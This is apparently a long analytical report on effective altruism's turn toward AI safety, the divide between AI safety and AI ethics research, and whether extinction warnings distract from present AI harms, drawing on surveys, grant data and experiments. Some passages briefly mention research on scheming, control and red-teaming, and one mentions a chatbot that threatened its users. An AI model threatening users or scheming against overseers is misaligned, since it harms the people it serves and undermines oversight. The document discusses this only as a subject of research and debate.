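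The records support the charge of neglect as applied to this fund, which does little for people who are poor or ill now, unless protection from a future disaster counts as help. But the fund accounts for less than 2% of the money in Moore's count. A critic who writes about Tallinn and a defender who writes about malaria nets can each describe their part of the movement accurately and still disagree about the whole.

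### Where people work

AI risk was the most common area of work in the 2024 EA Survey. Of the roughly 630 respondents who worked for an effective altruist organization or directly on an effective altruist cause, 42% named AI risk, 31% building the movement itself, 19% global health, 18% animal welfare and 14% biosecurity. Respondents could pick more than one area.

Global health gets half of the money and about a fifth of the workers who answered the survey. Part of the reason must be that global health money pays for nets, medicines, and health workers who may never have heard of effective altruism and have no reason to fill in its surveys. In AI safety, the money mostly pays researchers, many of whom belong to the movement. The survey therefore measures fairly well which causes attract committed members, but it badly undercounts the people the movement's money employs.

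AI safety is a small but fast-growing field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the number of full-time workers at about 1,100 in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. Three years earlier, the same author had counted 400. Training programmes expected to train another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though many will not find jobs in the field. By comparison, official statistics put the number of green jobs in the United Kingdom at 690,900 in 2023.

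The figure of 1,100 could be too high or too low. It covers organizations that the author could identify as working on AI safety, and one academic objected that it misses many researchers who do such work without using the name. The count lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. AI safety is also hard to separate from AI ethics, and the list includes the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford helped to found and which works mainly on harms that AI already causes.

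### The turn in career advice

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, is the clearest case of a group moving its effort from other causes to AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while continuing to cover many others. In April 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI could plausibly come within a decade and wanted to act before laws and norms were fixed.

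In the announcement, 80,000 Hours said it expected to publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AI for the foreseeable future and to do little or no research into careers outside AI. It acknowledged that other areas "will be more neglected" as a result, and hoped that groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers would fill the gap. It also distinguished work that would take time away from AI from work that wouldn't. Writing an article about global health leaves less time to write about AI, but adding a global health vacancy to the job board hardly makes it harder to list one in AI safety. Old articles would stay online, and the job board would still list jobs outside AI, with a higher bar.

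The change also affected individual advising. In a discussion called *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of 80,000 Hours' advising team said that advisers would still talk to people interested in other top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply a higher bar to anyone who wasn't mainly interested in AI. This matters because 80,000 Hours is one of the main ways people find effective altruism. By the end of 2025 it had 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update*, and its new career guide had two added chapters on AI.

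80,000 Hours denies that its values changed, and its reasoning supports this. It says it is still trying to do the most good, whatever the cause, and changed its plan because its forecast changed. The plan could therefore be a mistake if the forecast is wrong. Until January 2026, the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. The organization then changed this to "within the next decade" and explained that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. In November 2026, by contrast, the AI Futures Project moved its own forecasts earlier.

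### What members say they want

Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) summarizes the 2024 EA Survey, in which about 1,850 people answered questions about how the movement should divide its resources among causes. AI risk and global health tied for first place. About 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority, and 35% gave AI risk the highest rating, compared with 30% for global health. Global health led clearly in the first of these surveys, in 2015.

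The averages combine groups with different priorities. People who considered themselves highly engaged in the movement would give 38.9% of its resources to longtermist causes, a category that included catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged people would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term ones. Engagement predicted these answers better than age, sex or student status did. A newcomer who joins because of malaria nets will find that the most committed members often care more about other causes. The survey doesn't show whether involvement changes people's minds or whether those who mainly care about poverty are less inclined to get involved.

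These surveys of what members want can be compared with the movement's spending. The 2023 row in the table comes from about 600 answers to a smaller follow-up survey, which Elsey and Moss reported in *EA Survey*. The leaders' row comes from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* (2024), a survey of 25 people at a meeting of the movement's decision makers.

| Share of resources | People in the near term | Catastrophic risk and the long term | Animals |
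|---|---|---|---|
| What members wanted, 2023 | 30% | 39% | 24% |
| What members wanted, 2024 | 37% | 35% | 24% |
| What leaders wanted, 2024 | 23% | 45% | 24% |
| Where money went, 2025 | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The categories differ slightly from row to row, and the 50% counts only global health. Still, the movement spends a larger share on poor and sick people than its members say it should, and more than twice the share its leaders would choose. Even less engaged members asked for slightly less than global health gets. By the members' own standard, animals are the neglected group, since they get less than half the share that members and leaders say they want.

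Defenders who cite the spending as proof of what effective altruists care about are relying on donors whose priorities differ from the members', while critics who quote the members are describing an allocation that nobody has carried out. One commenter on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?* took the spending figures as convincing proof that effective altruist funding is centered on helping people now. That is a fair claim about the funding, but it would be wrong about the most committed people.

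The leaders' answers should be read with some caution. They had 30 minutes for the whole survey, several said they might have answered differently with more time, and the organizers had chosen them partly for their role in funding and public relations. They also disagreed widely, with the share for longtermist work ranging from about 25% to 80%. They leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas.

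Support for AI safety also differs from support for longtermism. Elsey and Moss report that in 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen slightly, but AI had become a higher priority. People who agree with the statement tend to rate AI higher, but something else must have driven the rise. Fear for people alive today is an obvious possible cause.

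### Who answers the surveys

All these surveys rely on people who choose to respond. Moore estimates that about 86,000 donors gave through effective giving organizations in 2025. That total counts some donors twice, but the 1,850 people who answered the 2024 survey still equal only about 2% of it. Someone who sends GiveWell $500 every December and never reads a forum is unlikely to have answered. Such donors may explain part of the gap between the survey and the accounts.

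In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, ran two surveys, one of about 125 alignment researchers and one of about 250 other people active in effective altruism. It recruited almost all of them through posts on two online forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the effective altruists found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, but expected other members to put AI first. Only about a quarter thought longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

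David Moss, who helps run the EA Survey, objected that this overstated the doubts. In his larger surveys, AI and biosecurity came out on top among people who worked for the movement's organizations. He added that someone can call every cause promising, whereas a question about resources forces a choice. His evidence is the better guide to priorities because he surveyed more people and asked a more precise question. But AE Studio's finding that members misjudge one another is still interesting. If people believe that everyone else puts AI first, some may keep quiet about malaria, and outsiders will hear mostly about AI.

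The survey of alignment researchers provides less evidence on the charge of neglect, because respondents rated lines of research and were never asked to weigh AI against poverty. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, compared with about two to one among the effective altruists. They scored high on a measure of compassion as a moral value, though lower than the effective altruists did. Most did not expect AGI within five years, and most doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment. The results fit a group of young specialists worried about their own subject, but they don't show whether these researchers also give to malaria charities.

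### Neglect compared with what

Whether any of this amounts to neglect depends on the comparison. Effective altruists look generous to the distant poor compared with other donors. Most charitable money in rich countries stays in the country and goes to institutions such as churches, universities and hospitals, while half of the movement's money goes to global health.

All of this spending is small compared with the need. The roughly $1 billion that went to global health in 2025 comes to about $1.40 for each of the 700 million people who live on less than $1.90 a day. The $200 million for animals comes to two cents for each animal that passes through an American factory farm in a year. By this standard nearly everybody neglects present suffering, including the movement's critics, so there is no special reason to single out people who work on AI. The shortfall is still a reason to care about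 each further $100 million, because the people who go without it are real and easy to find.

A stricter test is whether AI safety gets more money than its results justify. Coefficient Giving tries to apply a similar test. According to Berger, it has historically tried to set its budgets so that one more dollar would do about as much good in any area, and to move money whenever that stopped being true. The principle is sensible, but the foundation can apply it only by comparing an estimate from trials of bed nets with a guess about AI. If the guess is off by a factor of ten, the budgets will be wrong, and nobody will be able to detect the error from the accounts.

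### Where the money and people would otherwise have gone

The most important missing fact is where the money would have gone without the concern about AI. If Coefficient Giving had decided in 2025 that AI was harmless, it would have had another $111 million from forgoing the increase in technical safety grants alone. That money could have paid for bed nets or for work on pandemics or farm animals, or Good Ventures could have kept it for a later year.

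Berger's letter contains evidence for more than one of these. He says the foundation still faces some zero-sum choices between areas, so some of the money for AI probably came at the expense of other work. But he also says Good Ventures is eager to give faster and nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026. By Moore's figures, the foundation's total giving grew by about $350 million in 2025, roughly three times the increase for technical AI safety. That growth could have paid for the new safety grants without cuts to other areas, though those areas might have grown faster without the grants.

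Moore expects a wave of giving from people who got rich in the AI boom. Some of them were effective altruists long before it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who took the 10% pledge as a student. If they give partly to global health, money made in AI will help pay for things like malaria nets. Moore is unsure when the money will come or how they will spend it.

What people would have done if they hadn't gone into AI safety depends on who they are. A machine learning engineer who joins a safety team would probably otherwise have worked at a technology company, and Berger complains that his foundation has to compete for staff with AI companies that can pay them millions of dollars a year. Few such engineers would have gone to work for a malaria charity. But a student who comes to 80,000 Hours wanting to do good and undecided about the cause might have chosen global health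 if no one had advised her. A record of what such students chose before and after April 2025 would be better evidence of diversion than any of the totals.

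## What published research shows about the split between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety researchers' papers show what they study, which spending records don't. Several teams have counted these papers and found that safety and ethics researchers seldom discuss each other's positions, even though they work on many of the same technical problems. Most safety papers are about how current AI models behave, and fairly few are about extinction or the people AI already harms.

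### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are all those published at two conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took an existing collection of safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

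They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, from not at all (1) to as its central topic (4). The integration score measures how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields together. A paper that stays within one field gets a 1, and one that builds a method or framework to serve both gets a 4. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four combinations:

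| | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

95.4% of the papers do not engage with the other field. The table omits 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. By a simpler measure, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

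Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on the "near-term" and "long-term" labels and Stix and Maas's paper on policy agreements are examples of bridging. A paper on asking members of the public to help decide how a language model should behave is an example of coexistence, and it hardly discusses what safety researchers worry about. In one of the confrontational papers, ethics researchers called fears of losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns", arguing that an AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that much of this dispute is over how capable AI can become, which Bristow and colleagues also identified as perhaps the deepest difference between the camps. Open hostility is rare, as only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers are confrontational.

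The 95.4% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields but measure it only by low engagement scores. Someone who proposes a better test for biased lending and has no reason to mention superintelligence gets the lowest score without having refused anything. Most specialists ignore most neighbouring specialties, and it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusual without a similar count for other fields, such as privacy and fairness research.

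The findings also depend on which papers were collected. The safety collection is too broad, because its 35 laboratories include Google Research and Meta, which publish a lot of general machine learning research. One of its papers is about a faster way to generate images. The ethics collection is too narrow, because it leaves out ethics research published outside the venues it covers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that about two thirds of ethics papers at ten leading conferences appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. Researchers who publish there might well engage more with safety.

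Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on 272 papers. Their agreement with the model was moderate at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. Scoring mistakes would mostly affect the measured sizes of the small groups. If 2% of the disengaged papers belonged elsewhere, the other three groups together would be about 40% larger, but more than 93% of the papers would still be disengaged.

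### Problems and remedies in common

Two researchers can work on the same problem without ever mentioning each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss, and found a good deal of overlap:

| Shared problem | What ethics papers emphasize | What safety papers emphasize |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see how an AI reaches its output | Explanations that people can use to challenge a decision | Understanding and controlling the model's behaviour |
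| Benchmarks mislead | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability from design to use |
| Poorly documented training data | Copyright and abusive content | What the model memorizes and how well it generalizes |
| Conditions change after training | Whether decisions stay fair | Whether performance holds up |

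Both fields also try to teach AI systems human values, audit those systems, protect private data and defend models against misuse. Their papers have become more alike in wording over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the language of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of this convergence may come from researchers using the same AI writing tools.

The 59 bridging papers concentrate on whose values an AI should follow. About 31% deal with moral reasoning and norms, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None covers making models robust against attack, a subject of 20% of disengaged papers.

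Ignoring each other's work is risky for the two fields in engineering, because one field's safeguard can cause the harm that the other studies. Researchers have found that methods for reducing toxic text can bias a model against marginalized groups. Silva lists papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. This work was all presented as ethics research, so a safety team that doesn't read it may miss an already published fault in its own method.

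### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together rather than what the papers say. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from a safety list and an ethics list, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as purely safety (2,874 papers) or purely ethics (2,959) if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed (609) otherwise. They classified authors the same way and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

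Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, the share would have been roughly half, so the separation is real. But 51% of these authors were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two closed camps. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' stayed within their field. Those two figures produce exactly 83.1% overall if every author counts as either safety or ethics, so the calculation seems to leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. Either way, it hides the people who connect the fields.

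The 51% figure probably errs in the other direction, overstating the overlap between the two fields. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "interpretability" is on the safety list, so a safety researcher could count as mixed just for using the ordinary word "transparency".

Roytburg and Miller stress that the links between safety and ethics research depend heavily on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting researchers in the two fields, and found that 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence comes from a few prolific people writing with many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a field from 83.1% to 90.7%.

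The distance between authors is also weaker evidence of a split than it first appears. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics authors are slightly closer to safety authors than to one another, perhaps because ethics draws on so many disciplines.

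### The two arguments behind the separation

Roytburg and Miller think two arguments underlie the separation. The first, which they call the Distraction Argument, is the distraction claim applied to research, with the added complaint that marginalized groups have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with speculative risks. The second, the Scoping Argument, comes from engineers, who complain that calls for justice or inclusivity in AI ethics are often too vague for anyone to know what to change in a model.

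Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle either argument. A map of co-authors can't show that either one caused the separation, because people tend to write with colleagues from their own department, and the fields have different departments, funders and conferences.

The Scoping Argument is hard to accept as a description of the whole field, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled 370 papers as work on fairness metrics, which engineers can put straight into code. It may describe the work on institutions and power more accurately.

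On the Distraction Argument, Silva examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. The growth of safety evidently didn't shrink ethics, but ethics might have grown faster without it. The figures cover only research, not public attention.

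### Whether AI safety means distant risk

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation or nuclear power. This challenges the view, often held by both critics and supporters, that AI safety is the study of how a future AI might destroy humanity. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or distorted images that make a program misclassify its input. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which included theoretical work on machines that rewrite themselves and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

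The review's method made this result likely. It included machine learning papers found by searching databases for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", so work on making a classifier less sensitive to bad data counts as safety research. It left out most preprints and all of the online forums where people who fear extinction do much of their writing, and the search ended in November 2023, before the field's fastest growth. The review shows that a lot of work on present systems can reasonably be called safety research, but it provides less evidence about the community that works mainly on catastrophe.

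Silva used a definition closer to that community's own, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and got a surprisingly similar result. Of 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

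These counts leave out company reports, workshops and preprints, where more of the work on scheming may appear. They also don't show why researchers chose their subjects. Someone may study how a current model stores facts because she hopes to catch a future one lying. She would be treating near-term work as practice for long-run problems, but her paper would look the same if existential risk didn't concern her. The counts therefore support the claim that most published safety research is about present systems, but not that most safety researchers care mainly about present harms.

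### Present harms that safety papers rarely treat

Research on present AI systems does not always address the people those systems affect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that almost only ethics papers covered racial disparity, facial recognition, environmental inequity, algorithmic management of workers, and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. In Silva's count, 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

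Part of this gap comes from the sorting rules. Silva's instructions put research on social bias in language models under ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, whichever field they were in, and found that only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This result depends less on the sorting, and it suggests that researchers rarely think of racial harm as a safety issue.

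The omission matters more when companies build it into their rules. Silva notes that most leading developers' safety policies set out what the company will do if a model could help make weapons, but include no such threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also found gaps on topics other than race. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published up to March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities, and searched titles and abstracts for keywords about risks that arise once people use the products. These include medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, false answers and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers covered any of them. After dividing credit among co-authors, they counted eight company papers on misinformation,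 six on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction or relationships with chatbots. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many for the true shares to be large.

Ethics researchers also give little attention to some harms and groups, and someone harmed by a chatbot could have grounds to complain about both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled 843 papers as dealing with bias in automated decisions, 17 with emotional dependence on AI, 16 with the abuse of workers who label data, and 5 with psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI. Seventy-seven of Silva's 4,226 ethics papers named Black communities.

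### Why researchers leave people out

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of existential risk philosophy. Both explanations are plausible. A company has the best records of how its products affect people, and good legal reasons not to publish them. But counting papers can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out simpler ones, such as lack of time.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Respondents from every background agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people. They named time, money and access to participants as the main obstacles, and many also reported pressure from mentors or institutions. Technical researchers tended to value such research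 less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, so researchers with no interest in the other field were probably less likely to take part.

These answers make indifference less convincing as an explanation for every gap, though they don't rule it out. A technical researcher who has never run an interview may leave people out of her papers because she doesn't know how to study them.

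A paper can help victims without mentioning them. A method for finding out what a model has memorized can protect someone's medical records, even if its inventor was thinking about dangerous knowledge. A defendant with a biased risk score gains nothing from being mentioned in an abstract, but might benefit from a model-inspection tool that somebody built because they feared extinction.

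## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Ethics papers kept their share of AI research while safety papers multiplied, but people who say extinction warnings distract from present harms mostly mean the attention of newspapers, legislatures and foundations. Many of them made this claim in 2023, in response to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. At first, hardly anyone on either side offered evidence.

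### What the critics claim

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of language models. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors (2023) responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognize synthetic media. But they thought the letter steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, called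 ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

That June the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The editors also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate.

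In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for *Noema* magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained how warnings of extinction might draw attention from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have limited budgets. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to gather on a few subjects. Rules for different risks can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous one from spreading, but could also make it harder to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies.

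Richards and colleagues thought that attention to extinction hurts work on present harms but not the reverse. That doesn't follow from limited time and money, since a legislator who spends a year on facial recognition has less time for rogue AI. Their argument also needs the premise that solving present problems makes extinction less likely, which they more or less state at the end of the essay. This is a version of the practice argument. They also treated extinction as remote, which the AI Futures Project's forecasts now contradict. They still wanted some research on extinction to continue, and objected only to making it a global priority.

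More recent critics have focused on power and money. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the view that talk of an AI takeover distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, September 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus.

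Loi and colleagues accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this stops once longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by countless future generations, because no present harm can match the result. They also think the calculation favours dangers that are easy to model. They argue that human rights violations might weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but say that longtermists give it far less attention.

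The objection is weaker against those who fear extinction because it would kill people alive today, though they too may give a modest chance of everyone's death priority over a smaller harm that is certain.

As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They also describe a policy fellow it placed in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about extinction have money and access. To show that this influence draws attention from present harms, Loi and colleagues would also have to identify something that Heinrich or a funder would otherwise have done about those harms.

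### Replies from people who warn of extinction

Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, answered the critics in *TIME* that August. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argued that present harms and extinction share causes. One is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. For example, a health programme meant to direct care to the sickest patients used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the programme discriminated against them. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which Brauner and Chan blamed for Microsoft's rushed release of a chatbot that threatened its users.

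They proposed remedies that they thought would help with both:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that companies use
- independent audits of AI developers
- human control over critical decisions, and a ban on uses such as lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on social effects, and less for making AI smarter

Someone who campaigns for audits because she fears extinction may also help people who were denied loans by a biased system, depending on what the auditors look for. An auditor who tests only whether a model can help build a weapon won't discover that it discriminates. Brauner and Chan concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

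Price answered *Nature* with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe out the species. He doubts that the editors had the expertise to be confident that the danger was so small. This is a strong objection to dismissing the warnings, but it doesn't refute the claim that they distract from present harms, because a danger can deserve attention and still draw attention away from something else. Price's answer to that claim is to study short-term and long-term risks together.

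Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction claim into steps and found most of them unsupported. Critics say, for instance, that the warnings attract investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Critics also say the warnings lead politicians to legislate for future AI. But in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

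Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he isn't a neutral judge. The examples are also selective. But Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. For example, a company worried about toxic or biased output might focus on cleaning its training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

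| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

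Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

If warnings of extinction distracted these readers from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

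| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
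| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment, where people rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true change in the third experiment was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large loss of concern, but they can't exclude a small one. Hoes and Gilardi are more cautious in the body of the paper than in its title, writing that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

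In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. Perhaps they gave high scores to anything that sounded bad. If so, the impact ratings are a poor measure of their priorities.

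Some critics agreed with the result. When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from distraction among groups that try to influence policy. He didn't think the second had happened either, and said that the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other though they were unwilling to work together.

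### What ratings can't show

Narayanan may be right about policy, but we can't tell from the experiments. A participant can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, because rating one highly doesn't require rating the other lower. A Senate committee with time for one more hearing has to choose, as does a foundation with $5 million left in its budget or an editor with one space on the front page. Any of them could be just as worried about discrimination as before and still do less about it.

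The warnings could also affect whom governments ask for advice. A minister who comes to see AI mainly as a threat to human survival may appoint people who study loss of control and leave out those who study welfare fraud algorithms, even if she cares as much as before about the people such algorithms wrongly accuse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

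Another limit is that participants read five headlines and answered straight away, whereas a real campaign lasts for years. The control group had also lived through almost a year of prominent warnings by February 2024. If those warnings had already reduced people's concern for present harms, five more headlines might not have reduced it further.

A more demanding experiment would recruit legislative staff or grant officers, show some of them the warnings, and have everyone divide a fixed budget among AI problems, so that giving more to one would mean giving less to others. It would still leave out the pressure they face from colleagues, donors and voters.

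### Policies, searches and grants

Observational evidence can cover institutions, but it supports weaker conclusions about cause. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a study that Grunewald, who works in AI governance, carried out in late 2023. He disclosed that he was closer to the safety camp, and he considered none of his evidence conclusive on its own.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, still addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

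The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is some evidence that warnings of extinction do draw attention from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the other covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. Grunewald accepted this as some sign of crowding out, but thought it weaker than the evidence from the executive order because an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers. The organizers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That is a reasonable division of labour if those other bodies do the work, but the summit still gave heads of government and company executives a reason to spend two days mostly on one kind of risk.

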